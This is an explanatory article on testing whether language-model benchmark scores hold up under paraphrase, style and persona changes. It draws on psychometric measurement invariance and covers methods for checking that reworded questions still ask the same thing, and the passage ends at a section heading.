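# Testing whether LLM benchmark scores survive paraphrase, persona and style changes, and telling bias from difficulty

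## Benchmark scores, rewording and what counts as bias

A benchmark for large language models is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. Researchers give the same set to many models, and each model's score is its accuracy, the share of questions it answers correctly. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, describes a benchmark as a task and a metric that together stand for some phenomenon. In GSM8K, a widely used collection of grade-school word problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to solve the problems, and the metric is an exact match between the model's answer and the stored one. An *item* is one question with its correct answer.

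A leaderboard ranks models by their benchmark scores. This makes models easy to compare, but *Reality Check* (2025) warns that relying heavily on leaderboards leads developers to optimise models for the test at the expense of performance elsewhere. Companies and governments also base consequential decisions about releasing models partly on evaluations of this kind, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

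Most benchmarks word each item in only one way, but people ask language models the same thing in many ways, with more or less formality, in dialect, or with typing errors. Each wording of an item is a *version*, and the benchmark's own version is the *original*. In *The Wording Effect*, Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) object to the usual practice of treating the original as if it represented every way of asking the same problem.

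Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, proposes treating a benchmark's questions as random draws from an unseen, infinitely large population of questions. The score is then an estimate, with a standard error of √(p(1−p)/n) for accuracy p on n items. For a model that answers 84% of 500 items correctly, the standard error is about 1.6 percentage points. Wordings can be treated the same way, since each item has a population of possible versions and the benchmark includes only one. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) treats correctness as a distribution over equivalent wordings. A model that would answer seven of ten versions of an item correctly still receives either a 1 or a 0 for that item.

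This luck would mostly average out over hundreds of items if the original wordings were random draws, but they are not. A small group of authors often writes all the questions, usually in tidy standard prose, and the same instructions tend to surround each one. Adding more items does not shrink an effect that all items share. Bean and colleagues point out that designers of human exams seldom repeat a question in several phrasings, but recommend doing so for language models because small prompt changes are known to affect them.

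### What can change while the question stays the same

A tester can separately alter each part of the text that a model receives. The table shows the relevant forms of an invented item whose correct answer is 16.

| What changes | What the model receives |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the original) | Question: A tank holds 240 litres of water. A pump removes 15 litres a minute. How many minutes does the pump take to empty the tank? |
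| Template | Solve the problem below and write only the final number on the last line. A tank holds 240 litres of water. A pump removes 15 litres a minute. How many minutes does the pump take to empty the tank? |
| Wording (a paraphrase) | Question: If a pump takes 15 litres of water out of a tank each minute, how many minutes will it need to drain all 240 litres? |
| Style | Question: ok so theres a tank w 240 litres of water in it, pump takes out 15 litres a min. how many mins til its empty |
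| Rewriting persona (a retired farmer) | Question: I've got a tank out by the barn with 240 litres of water in it, and the pump draws off 15 litres every minute. How many minutes before she's dry? |
| User persona | I am a retired farmer. Question: A tank holds 240 litres of water. A pump removes 15 litres a minute. How many minutes does the pump take to empty the tank? |
| Assigned persona | You are a retired farmer. Answer in that role. Question: A tank holds 240 litres of water. A pump removes 15 litres a minute. How many minutes does the pump take to empty the tank? |

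The *template* is everything around the question (the instructions, labels, layout and required answer format). A *paraphrase* is a rewording that should ask exactly the same thing. *Style* is how someone writes (formality, dialect, sentence structure, spelling) rather than what they ask. Paraphrase and style overlap in practice, since few people can change register without also changing some words.

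Studies use the word "persona" for three different operations and do not always distinguish them. A *rewriting persona* is a description of a person whose style a language model imitates when it rewrites the item, so the item's text changes. A *user persona* describes the person asking and leaves the item's text unchanged. An *assigned persona* is a role that the tested model is told to play. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example "answer as if you are an introvert".

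These differences affect how to interpret results. Thakur and colleagues list ten "persona framings" among their rewordings, and their artist version of a problem about the thickness of books places the shelf in the reader's studio and rewords the sentences. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) counts personas among the information that a tester adds to a prompt. A lower score could therefore come from the rewritten question in Thakur and colleagues' version, but only from the added text in *Brittlebench*, where the question is unchanged. A model assigned the persona of a poor student may also give wrong answers because it is following the instruction.

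### The findings of 2023 and 2024

Much of the later work starts from two studies of models that are now several generations old. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the formatting of prompts: the capitals in labels such as "Passage" and "Answer", the punctuation and spacing between fields, and the numbering of options. They tested three sizes of LLaMA-2, two Falcon models and GPT-3.5-Turbo on 53 multiple-choice and classification tasks, sampling ten plausible formats for each task. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst formats was 7.5 points, and the largest difference they report was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led the other by at least two points in one format, there was about a 14% chance that it trailed by at least two points in another.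 Both leads were statistically significant in roughly three quarters of those reversals.

In *State of What Art?* (2024), Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues tested the wording of instructions rather than formatting. They had GPT-3.5-Turbo write more than 200 paraphrases of the instructions for each task, removed the faulty ones by hand, and ran 20 models on 39 tasks, for some 6.5 million instances. Replacing "excludes" with "lacks" lowered the average performance of Flan-T5-large by 28% and raised that of the larger Flan-T5-XL by 46%. On one task, T0pp ranked first under one instruction and ninth under another. Model rankings agreed strongly across instructions on only two of the 25 tasks with machine-written paraphrases. The most extreme differences are partly due to chance. Each instruction ran on just 100 samples, so the standard error of a score can reach five points, and the researchers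 could pick their examples from hundreds of instructions. But chance does not explain the general pattern, since a test across all the instructions for a task found significant differences on 21 of the 25 tasks.

### Ability, difficulty and measurement invariance

More recent models' scores still shift when the wording changes, and the size of the shift depends heavily on the kind of change. Romanou and colleagues measured the average loss under the worst change of each kind on six multiple-choice benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.5 lost 0.38% under paraphrase and 6.49% under word-level damage such as typos. GPT-5, with its internal reasoning set to a minimum, lost 5.66% and 9.32%. Some open-weight models did slightly better on paraphrased questions. Romanou and colleagues suggest that paraphrase may have had a mild effect either because the models are robust to it or because the language model that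 wrote the paraphrases made the questions easier by standardising their language.

Telling those readings apart requires two concepts from psychometrics, the science of educational and psychological testing. *Ability* is the unobserved quantity that a benchmark is meant to measure in a model, such as skill at multi-step arithmetic. *Difficulty* is how much ability a particular version demands for a given chance of a correct answer. A score depends on both, so a change in the score is not enough to tell which of them caused it.

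A third concept, *measurement invariance*, is a requirement for fair comparison. A test meets it when, at equal ability, the chance of each response does not depend on the test-taker's group or the version of the question. *Assessing Measurement Invariance for Applied Research*, a textbook by Wells, introduces the idea with an instrument that estimates the perimeter of objects. If a circle and a rectangle have the same true perimeter, the instrument should give the same estimate for both. If it regularly overestimates rectangles, its results depend on shape, which is irrelevant to the comparison.

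The standard formal statement comes from Meredith (1993), in *Measurement Invariance, Factor Analysis and Factorial Invariance*, who credits the definition to an earlier paper by Mellenbergh. In the terms used here it reads:

F(X | ability, group) = F(X | ability)

X is the response, F is its probability distribution, and the vertical bar means "given". The equation requires that once ability is known, knowing the group adds nothing to a prediction of the response. For an item with only right and wrong answers it reduces to a statement about one probability:

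P(correct | ability, group) = P(correct | ability)

Meredith was considering groups of people defined by attributes such as sex, age and ethnicity. To apply the condition to rewording, we replace "group" with "version". Suppose models at a certain level of ability have an 80% chance of solving the water-tank problem in its original wording. Invariance across versions then requires that they also have an 80% chance with the farmer's wording, and that the chances for the two wordings match at every other level of ability.

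Because this condition matches on ability, it does not require equal scores. One family of models may do worse than another on every version simply because it is worse at arithmetic. Psychometricians call such a real difference in ability "impact", and it is compatible with perfect invariance. An item shows *differential item functioning*, or DIF, when it is easier or harder for one group than another, or in one version than another, after matching on ability.

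Ability is much harder to measure than a perimeter. A more accurate tape measure can settle which objects really have equal perimeters, but Wells notes that the social sciences have no gold standard for the unobserved variables they study. Meredith describes invariance as an idealisation that nobody can conclusively establish in practice. He adds that a test may be invariant with respect to one attribute but not another, so benchmark scores that survive paraphrase may still shift with dialect.

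It is also unclear whether all language models share one ability that a benchmark can measure. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, discuss MMLU, a broad multiple-choice benchmark with 1,763 questions on law and 303 on chemistry. Training a model further on legal text raises its average score but hardly improves its general intelligence. They conclude that researchers cannot assume invariance between models, though they accept leaderboards as a way of ranking models rather than measuring them. Their objection applies more strongly to broad mixtures like MMLU than to a narrow set of arithmetic problems. In both cases, comparing models "at equal ability" is meaningful only to the extent that the benchmark measures a single ability.

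### Bias and prejudice

In measurement, *bias* is a score difference at equal ability caused by something the benchmark is not meant to measure. Meredith argues that bias in an item probably depends on unobserved variables that are irrelevant to the test-maker's main goal. Familiarity with a dialect is such a variable in an arithmetic test, but in a test of dialect comprehension it is the ability being measured, so the same low score would not show bias. The benchmark's purpose therefore has to be clear before anyone can call a score difference biased.

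In everyday usage, by contrast, "bias" usually means prejudice against a social group. Prejudice is one possible cause of measurement bias. A model might have learned from its training data to assume that speakers of a certain dialect know little, and so give them worse answers. But a model that had seen very little text in the dialect could show the same drop in score. Stray spaces can also lower a score, though they aren't associated with any social group. And a model may solve arithmetic equally well in all dialects but still make demeaning remarks about their speakers, which an accuracy score would not measure.

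### Rival explanations of a lower score

Suppose a model answers 84% of 500 original items correctly and 80% of the reworded versions, a net loss of 20 correct answers. There are at least six possible explanations, and several can be true at once. They have very different consequences for someone who relies on the score.

The drop may be due to chance. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can yield a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. A *flip*, a change between correct and incorrect on the same item when only the version changes, can therefore occur even if the new wording had no effect. Romanou and colleagues ran each version only once, so they treat the variation they attribute to prompts as an upper bound. Small gaps between models can also be due to chance. *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for such comparisons,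 reports that in one public comparison a third of the gaps between neighbouring ranks were not statistically significant. A user has no reason to act on a drop that is due to chance.

A score can also drop because the grader missed correct answers. If a model correctly replies "sixteen minutes" to the water-tank question, a program that searches for the characters "16" will mark it wrong. *Format Sensitivity Index* (2026), drawing on 140,000 outputs from four models, reports that whether software could parse an answer explained much of the difference in accuracy between output formats. Researchers dispute how much this problem affects the older evidence. According to the summary in *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026), Hua and colleagues' *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) traces much of the reported sensitivity to crude methods of extracting answers. A person who reads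 the model's replies can disregard a drop of this kind, but it matters to a company that feeds them into another program, because that program may also fail to parse them.

The rewording may have broken the item, so that the stored answer is no longer correct or the question no longer has one. Thakur and colleagues give the example of changing "8 days" to "72 hours", when 8 days is 192 hours. If one reworded item in twenty were broken and the model behaved exactly as before on the rest, its score would fall from 84% to about 80%, which is the entire drop in the example. That drop would not be evidence about the model, and the tester would have to repair the items. Even a single failure can be hard to classify. In the book-thickness problem, one reworded version turns stated facts into questions ("How much less thick is the third book than the second book?"), and the model Phi-4 replied that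 it had insufficient information. Thakur and colleagues count this as a failure by the model, but that is correct only if the reworded version still contained the thicknesses.

Memorisation reverses the usual interpretation. A high score indicates general skill only if the model did not train on the benchmark's data. *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes this condition as increasingly difficult to satisfy. A model that has seen the water-tank question may recall "16" without doing the division. In that case the original score was too high, the scores on the reworded versions are closer to the model's real ability, and a user should trust the 80%.

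The new version may also demand more of the skill the benchmark measures. If the pump removes a quarter of a litre each second, the answer is still 16 minutes, but the solver has to convert units first. The usual checks on rewording do not ensure equal difficulty. Thakur and colleagues require that a reader of the new version would reach the same answer, and they allow unit conversions. Romanou and colleagues require that the expected answer stays the same and that no necessary information is lost. If difficulty explains the gap between 84% and 80%, the scores are results on two different tests, and models should be compared only on the same version.

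Finally, the model may handle the wording badly even though the question demands no more arithmetic than before. This is bias in the measurement sense, and it has the most direct consequences for people who write that way, because they will get worse answers than the published score would lead them to expect. It is also the explanation that is easiest to confuse with an increase in the question's difficulty. If twenty models all lose four points on a dialect version, that version may be harder for everyone, or all twenty may have acquired the same weakness from similar training data. The responses fit both explanations equally well, and collecting more of the same kind will not separate them. That requires other evidence, such as how people who know the dialect do on both versions.

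## Making reworded questions and checking that they still ask the same thing

Rewording a question can break it or make it harder, and either problem can lower the score even when the model is not at fault. Testers therefore need to check the new versions for both problems before trusting any result. The checks depend on the rewording method, because each method keeps some parts of a question fixed and leaves others open to error.

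### Free paraphrase

The simplest method is to ask a language model to reword the question. *RoParQ* (2025), a collection of reworded multiple-choice questions, used little more than an instruction to paraphrase the question and keep its meaning. This instruction doesn't specify what counts as part of the meaning, which leaves that to the rewriting model.

Free paraphrase can also produce near-copies, which are of little use for testing. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, gave GPT-4.1-mini a hint with each request, about either structure (reorder the clauses, compress the phrasing) or style (formal, casual, polite). They then discarded any candidate if the words it shared with the original made up more than 80% of the shorter text.

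Paraphrasing errors can be small. In *FormInv*, Thomas and Thomas (2026) examined MathCheck, a mathematics benchmark that used GPT-4-Turbo to write its paraphrases. One paraphrase changed "four times as old as" to "four times more than", which on a strict reading means five times as old.

Multiple-choice questions add a difficulty, because a reworded question may no longer fit its answer options. In *LLMs Show Surface-Form Brittleness Under Paraphrase Stress Tests* (2025), the rewriter may change only the question, not the options, and must keep numbers, units and names as they are. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which rewords survey questions, shows the rewriter the fixed options and then asks a model, in a separate yes-or-no question, whether those options make sense as answers. The *RoParQ* rewriters also saw the correct answer. This helps keep the paraphrase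 in the right context, but it may also lead the rewriter to a wording that points more clearly to the answer.

A program can do some of the checking for mathematics questions. In *Large Reasoning Models Are (Not Yet) Multilingual Latent Reasoners* (2026), a paraphrase passes only if it contains exactly the same numbers as the original; otherwise, the rewriter tries again. This catches lost or altered numbers but not misplaced ones. For example, if a question describes a tank that holds 240 litres and a pump that removes 15 litres a minute, a paraphrase that swaps the two numbers would pass.

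### Synonym replacement and the Maslow item

A tester can limit the rewriter to swapping in synonyms, which keeps the word order roughly the same. Kostić, Fallon and colleagues (2026) did this with Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct in *Same Meaning, Different Scores*. They told the model to preserve the meaning and any specialist terms, and to list every replacement along with the new text. For SQuAD, a reading test in which the answer is a phrase from a passage, the model also had to leave that phrase intact.

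One of their examples comes from MMLU. The question says that Abraham Maslow thought some motives more imperative to survival than others, and asks which approach expresses this idea. The synonym version changes "motives" to "motivations" and "imperative" to "crucial", which does little harm. It also changes all four options:

| Original option | Synonym version |
|---|---|
| Homeostatic regulation | Equilibrium regulation |
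| Goal-setting | Objective-establishing |
| Expectancy-value | Anticipation-benefit |
| Hierarchy of needs (correct) | Ladder of necessities (correct) |

The original item tests whether someone knows that Maslow's theory is called the "hierarchy of needs". The paraphrase replaces that name with "Ladder of necessities", which has roughly the same literal meaning but isn't what the theory is called. None of the reworded options is a standard term in psychology, so a test-taker who knows the theory must first work out that "Ladder of necessities" refers to it. A test-taker who has never heard of Maslow can reason that a ladder has higher and lower rungs, which fits the idea that some motives matter more than others. The rewording could therefore make the item harder for some models and easier for others. In either case the item no longer tests knowledge of a named theory, so a changed answer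 is poor evidence about how well a model handles changes in wording.

The instruction to keep specialist terms should have prevented this but didn't. Checking only the answer would not catch it either, because the last option is still the best of the four. Kostić and colleagues report no human review of the rewrites. They found that synonyms lowered models' accuracy on MMLU far more than grammatical changes did, but without a count of the replaced names, we can't tell how much of that difference comes from items like this one. Counting them would take fairly little work, since the pipeline already lists its replacements. A reviewer could search the list for names and technical terms instead of reading all 15,858 questions.

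### Rearranging the grammar

Grammatical rearrangement instead keeps the words and moves them. In Kostić and colleagues' second pipeline, the parser spaCy splits the text into sentences and labels the subject, object and clauses of each. Rules then determine which changes the sentence allows. For example, turning an active sentence into a passive one requires a subject and a direct object, and the main verb may not be "have", since "a lid is had by the tank" is not English. Other rules cover moving a clause ("That the tank leaks is obvious" becomes "It is obvious that the tank leaks") and moving a question word. If several changes are possible, the program picks one at random, and Llama applies it to the main clause only.

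The grammatical version of the Maslow item keeps all four options and reads "This is expressed by which of the following approaches?" It tests the same knowledge as the original. But few people would phrase a question this way, so a drop in accuracy on such versions shows sensitivity to odd word order more than to the way users write.

Rearranging a sentence can also change its meaning. Thomas and Thomas describe a theorem about which numbers zero divides. Rewriting it in the passive turned it into a claim about a number that "is divided by zero", which is undefined. All four models they tested correctly rejected the statement.

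In *Say It Another Way*, Chataigner, Ma and colleagues (2025) asked language models to make one specific change at a time, such as using different prepositions, drawing on an existing taxonomy of 25 kinds of paraphrase. They could not find instructions that kept Mistral-7B from also adding synonyms, so they stopped using it. GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 did better. Human annotators accepted 89% and 82% of their preposition versions, respectively, excluding texts the models left unchanged.

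### Families defined by logical rules

In mathematics, a rule of logic can sometimes guarantee that two statements are equivalent. Thomas and Thomas start from 103 theorems in a library written for Lean, a program that checks proofs. A model is given each theorem as a statement in ordinary language and answers true or false. GPT-4o then writes up to eight paraphrases of each statement, one for each family of changes that applies.

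| Family | Illustration | What supports the equivalence |
|---|---|---|
| Surface syntax | "gives" for "yields" | Context |
| Quantifier | "for any x" for "for every x" | Context |
| Active and passive | "0 is divisible by n" for "n divides 0" | Context |
| Notation | "n % n" for "n mod n" | A proof rule |
| Connective | "exactly when" for "if and only if" | A rule of thumb |
| Order of comparison | "0 ≤ √x" for "√x ≥ 0" | A proof rule |
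| Unpacked definition | "has exactly two positive divisors" for "is prime" | A proof rule |
| Equivalent vocabulary | "b is a multiple of a" for "a divides b" | A proof rule |

The proof rules cover a change only in the abstract, and GPT-4o can still make it incorrectly. One theorem states that a + b = b + a in a certain kind of algebraic structure. When GPT-4o spelled out the definition of that structure, it left out the condition that makes addition commutative, so the paraphrase was false. A change can also fail if it depends on context that the paraphrase omits. For example, the square of a number's absolute value equals the square of the number if the number is real, but not necessarily if it is complex, and one paraphrase said only "a number" without specifying that it was real.

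The connective family caused the most trouble. One original statement was that if a number divides both m and n, it also divides m + n. GPT-4o reworded this to say that a number divides the sum "exactly when it divides each". That phrase means "if and only if", so it adds the converse, which is false: 2 divides 1 + 1 but doesn't divide 1. A model that answers "false" has understood the new sentence correctly but is marked wrong, because the answer key is still "true".

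### Human rewriting

A human writer who knows the subject would not rename Maslow's theory and needs no list of forbidden changes. Human rewriting is rare because it is slow. Thomas and Thomas surveyed how eight mathematics and prompting benchmarks handle paraphrases, and listed one with manually written variants and one that combines a language model with human annotators. Human rewriting also has two problems. A writer who knows the answer may clear up an ambiguity without noticing, and if one person writes all the formal versions and another all the casual ones, differences between the writers are mixed with differences between the styles. Having each writer produce every style for a share of the items avoids the second problem.

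### Checking the meaning before running the models

Human reviewers need specific criteria because "same meaning" is too broad. Li, Hu and colleagues (2024) set four in *PertEval*, a toolkit for rewording knowledge tests. The new version must carry the same information, which explicitly rules out changing the names of entities. A person should be able to reach the answer by the same reasoning. The answer must be equivalent, and the question must state its context and aim clearly. The rule about names would have excluded the Maslow version. The rule about reasoning is stricter than most studies require, since it would also exclude a water-tank question that now needs a unit conversion.

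Reviewers disagree about whether a paraphrase still asks the same thing, even when they have criteria for deciding. Two annotators who read 30 of the paraphrases in *FormInv* reached a kappa of 0.47, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They settled the cases they disagreed on by discussion.

Researchers can seldom check every rewording by hand, so most studies use language models as judges. Faghih and colleagues used two, GPT-5 and GPT-5.4-mini, neither of which had written the paraphrases. On 1,072 pairs of questions, human annotators agreed with the full checking procedure about 97% to 98% of the time. This is the best evidence of its kind here, but the pairs came from two sets of factual questions and GSM8K, not from MMLU, where specialist terms are common. Thakur and colleagues replaced their judging and rewriting models and found that the ranking of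 the tested models by fragility hardly changed. They acknowledge that this shows agreement among language models, not with people, so the models could all be making the same mistakes.

The wording of the judge's instructions matters too. The judge in *Hallucination-R1* (2026) must reject a paraphrase that changes a key entity, but may accept "similar words" for the main entities. A judge could pass "Ladder of necessities" under that exception.

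An *entailment test* is more definite, because it checks whether the second text must be true if the first is. It has to run in both directions, as the theorem about divisors shows. The faulty "exactly when" version entails the original because it contains the original claim and adds another, so only the test from the original to the paraphrase reveals the addition. Entailment is less informative about whether two versions are equally difficult, and a model that runs the test can make the same mistakes as any other judge.

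Similarity scores are much weaker evidence that a reworded question still asks the same thing. Chataigner and colleagues computed BERTScore, which compares texts using a language model's internal representations and gives identical texts a score of 1. The median for the preposition versions was above 0.99 for both rewriters, although annotators had rejected more than a tenth of these versions. A single wrong word barely changes the score. The team also wrote rules based on which parts of speech had changed. Across both rewriters, these rules caught 14 of the 30 faulty versions and wrongly rejected 10 of the 182 sound ones.

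Symbolic algebra is the most conclusive check where it applies. The tester translates both versions into formulas, and a program such as SymPy checks whether they are equivalent. For the water tank, both should reduce to 240/15. Thomas and Thomas use SymPy for the algebraic families and have also used Lean to prove a handful of equivalences and refute a few faulty paraphrases. However, the program checks only the formulas. If the tester reads "four times more than" as "four times as many as", the check will pass even though the wording is still ambiguous.

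### Using the models' answers to find faulty versions

The tested models' answers can reveal faulty paraphrases that reviewers missed. Thomas and Thomas give a panel of models both the original and the paraphrase, and flag the paraphrase if at least six of nine models, or three of four in a smaller panel, pass the original and fail the paraphrase. The idea is that if a paraphrase has become false, competent models will label it false, and the answer key will mark them all wrong. An audit costs less than $10.

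They first tried the audit on their own data. The two annotators had found 7 of 15 connective paraphrases wrong, and the audit flagged all seven. Removing them cut the failure rate for that family from 22% to about 11%, so half of the models' apparent weakness came from faulty questions. Fifteen paraphrases are too few to establish a general error rate (the true share could plausibly be from a fifth to nearly three quarters), but the result is a clear reason not to trust an instruction to preserve the truth value.

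They then applied the audit to MathCheck, which has 129 groups, each with an original problem and its paraphrase. It flagged four groups. After their removal GPT-4o fell from second to fourth among the four models tested, behind Claude Haiku and DeepSeek V3. The percentages correspond to very small counts:

| Model | Both versions correct, all 129 groups | Both versions correct, 125 groups |
|---|---|---|
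| Claude Sonnet | 123 | 123 |
| GPT-4o | 122 | 119 |
| Claude Haiku | 121 | 121 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 120 | 120 |

Only GPT-4o lost credit, because it alone had answered three of the four flagged paraphrases as the key required. The change in ranking depends on those three groups and on gaps of one or two groups between models. If the three paraphrases were difficult rather than faulty, GPT-4o deserved the second place it lost in the audit. They may also have been easier for GPT-4o to follow because an earlier model from the same developer wrote them.

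The audit detects a fault only when it changes the models' marks. In a controlled test, Thomas and Thomas deliberately wrote faulty paraphrases of university mathematics. The audit caught all eight that turned a true statement into a false one or the reverse. It missed one where the original and the paraphrase were both false, since the answer in the key was still correct. The Maslow version has the same property. In MathCheck, reading 40 groups by hand turned up four errors that the audit had not flagged. It missed one of these, the "four times more than" paraphrase, because the models gave the intended answer even though the strict answer had changed.

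The opposite error, deleting a sound rewording, is more serious for anyone studying sensitivity to wording. The audit would make this error whenever every model gets a sound rewording wrong, because the results look the same as for a faulty one. One of the four flagged MathCheck groups may be such a case. Its original question mentions 0.5 hours a day for seven days and has the answer 35. The paraphrase says 30 minutes a day, and all four models multiplied by 30 and got 2,100. Thomas and Thomas classify this as a paraphrase that lost its units. But if the paraphrase still gave its rate per hour, the answer was still 35 and the models had failed to convert minutes to hours. The paraphrase would then be valid but harder, and deleting it would remove a genuine result.

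Statistics across a larger group of models can help with some of these cases. In *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025) looked for flawed questions in ordinary benchmarks. They start with a table of right and wrong answers, with one row per model and one column per question. Reporting a total score assumes that the total captures everything the answers reveal about ability. If so, the chance of a correct answer to any question rises with ability. Models that answer one question correctly should then tend to answer the others correctly, and each question should correlate positively with the total. A question that weak models pass and strong models fail breaks this pattern.

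The researchers ranked questions by how badly each one broke it, and experts read the 50 most suspicious in each of nine benchmarks. In the benchmark with the most confirmed flaws, 42 of the 50 (84%) had a real flaw. Some flaws were in the grading. For one GSM8K question with the answer 7 dollars, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". When the researchers reviewed 100 GSM8K questions with the help of a language model, they found about 30 invalid, nearly all because of grading faults. When a question is flagged, it is therefore worth checking the models' replies as well as the question.

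A tester can apply this to rewording by entering each version as its own column and comparing it with its original. The false "exactly when" theorem should stand out, because strong models will reject it and weaker ones may accept it. A sound but harder version should keep its positive correlation, since the strongest models will still do best on it. This is an advantage over the audit, which counts failures without regard to which models fail. If every model fails, however, the column has no variation, so the tester can't compute a correlation. The method also needs many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. In a benchmark that mixes several skills, even a good question can correlate negatively with the rest.

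### Comparing a rewrite with another rewrite

A version can pass all these checks and still differ from the original in unrequested ways. A rewriter told to make a question informal may also shorten it, correct its grammar or put the numbers first. Comparing the informal version with the original measures the effects of all these changes together. Paraphrasing the same question repeatedly gives a partial control. In *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025), average accuracy was 0.54 on both the first and the last paraphrase. That suggests neither set of paraphrases was harder than the other, but both could differ from the originals in the same way.

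Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2025), in *RATE*, offer a more deliberate solution. They were studying reward models, which assign a score to a piece of text and help to train language models. They wanted to know how much one attribute of a text, such as a positive tone, changes its score when all else stays the same. Their method is to rewrite twice:

1. Take a text y that lacks the attribute, and have a language model rewrite it so that it has the attribute. Call the result Re(y, 1).
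2. Have the same language model rewrite that result so that it lacks the attribute again. This gives Re(Re(y, 1), 0).
3. Score both rewrites and subtract: R(Re(y, 1)) − R(Re(Re(y, 1), 0)).
4. For texts that have the attribute to begin with, go the other way round, and subtract the score without the attribute from the score with it: R(Re(Re(y, 0), 1)) − R(Re(y, 0)).
5. Average the differences over all texts.

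Both texts in each pair are rewrites, and the original is not used in the subtraction. The rewriter's habits should therefore affect both texts and cancel out.

Reber and colleagues tested this on whether a film review starts with a vowel, which should not affect its score. They added typing errors only to reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant and also corrected the typing errors without being asked, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite suggests that starting with a vowel lowers the score by two points. A second rewrite started with a vowel again, had no typing errors and also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an estimate of zero. Over the whole set of reviews, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many errors the researchers added, while the single-rewrite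 estimate moved further from zero as they added more.

The estimator is unbiased if the unrequested changes do not depend on the direction of the rewrite and their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the attribute. Reber and colleagues present these conditions as sufficient, but do not claim that every rewriter meets them.

For benchmark items the score is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Nearly all originals are in standard prose, so only one direction is available. The rewriter turns each original q into an informal version, then turns that version back into standard prose, and the tested model answers both. If C stands for the mark, the effect of informality is the average of

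C(Re(q, informal)) − C(Re(Re(q, informal), standard))

Suppose a model scores 84% on the original questions, 80% on the informal versions and 82% on the versions rewritten back into standard prose. Informality then accounts for only two of the four percentage points lost. The other two were lost either because rewriting itself changed the questions or because the model no longer saw wording it had memorised, since neither rewrite reproduces the original exactly.

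The method's assumptions are less safe here than they were for reward models. A rewriter may tidy a text when making it standard and leave it untidy when making it informal, so its side effects would depend on the direction of the rewrite. Effects on marks of 0 and 1 also don't simply add up, because a small clarification changes nothing on an item that the model already answers correctly in every version. Both rewrites need checking against the original, because if the first drops a condition, the second will probably lack it too, and the model may fail both, which would make the style look harmless. The method also requires an attribute that a rewriter can reverse. A plain paraphrase has no opposite, so the closest equivalent is to compare several paraphrases by the same rewriter with one another.

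### What filtering does to the set of items

Discarding versions judged faulty can change which items remain, because hard items are more likely to be dropped. A rewriter has more chances to make a mistake in a long problem with many conditions, and a judge that cannot solve a hard problem may reject a sound version of it.

The tester should compare the original and reworded versions only on items that pass the checks, because dropping the other items can itself change the score. Suppose a benchmark has 400 easy items, of which a model answers 90% correctly, and 100 hard ones, of which it answers 60% correctly, for a published score of 84%. If 95% of the easy items but only half of the hard ones pass, 430 items remain, and the model would score 86.5% on their original wordings. If it scores 84% on the reworded versions, it has lost 2.5 points, but a comparison with the published score would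 show no change. Even when the same items are compared, the result applies only to those items and not to the full benchmark.

Filtering can remove many questions. Faghih and colleagues kept only those with at least five valid versions, and their analysis of MATH-500 covers 106 of its 500 problems. *RoParQ* keeps questions that a judge model got consistently right in some versions but not in others. This is a sensible way to collect difficult cases, but the share of unstable answers in such a collection can't be used to estimate how common they are in the source benchmarks. Li and colleagues validated their rewrites partly by taking questions that every model in a group had answered correctly and checking that a strong model did equally well on the old and new versions. These are the easiest questions, and a rewriter that handles them safely may still damage harder ones.

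Filtering paraphrases by the models' own answers affects scores more directly, because removing those that most models fail will raise the average score on the rest, whether or not the removed paraphrases were faulty. In the MathCheck audit, Claude Haiku's score rose from 93.8% to 96.8% without the model answering any more questions correctly.

Retrying a failed rewording instead of dropping the item keeps more of the benchmark, but it still favours wordings that the rewriter produces easily and that are familiar to the judge. It can also leave some items with many more versions than others. Thakur and colleagues ended up with between 3 and 92 per item. Averaging within each item before averaging across items keeps items with many versions from dominating the score.

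### An acceptance procedure

1. Before any rewriting, mark what may not change in each item: numbers, units, conditions, names and technical terms. Keep the answer options verbatim unless their wording is the subject of the test.
2. Use one rewriter to produce several versions of each item. For a change of style, also have it rewrite each version back into standard prose.
3. Check the marked parts by program and the algebra symbolically where possible. Then test entailment in both directions with a model that did not write the versions. Let the rewriter retry a fixed number of times.
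4. Have two people who know the subject read a random sample of accepted and rejected versions without seeing any model's answers. If one accepted version in twenty is faulty, a sample of 60 has about a 95% chance of containing at least one. Decide beforehand how many faults will send the whole batch back.
5. After running the models, use the cross-model audit and item statistics to choose versions for a second reading. Remove a version only if a reader can name the fault in the question. If the fault is in the grading, repair the grader and keep the version.
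6. Publish the number of items and versions lost at each step, the original-wording accuracy on kept and lost items, and the results with and without the versions removed in step 5.

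## Varying who writes the question and who the model is told is asking

The wording of a question depends partly on who writes it. To test whether this affects scores, testers can have a language model rewrite each question as a given persona would, or pay people to rewrite it in a dialect they speak. They can also keep the original wording and tell the model who is asking (a user persona) or what role to play (an assigned persona). Rewording then can't explain a lower score, but adding the persona introduces other possible explanations.

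### A language model writing as 1,200 people

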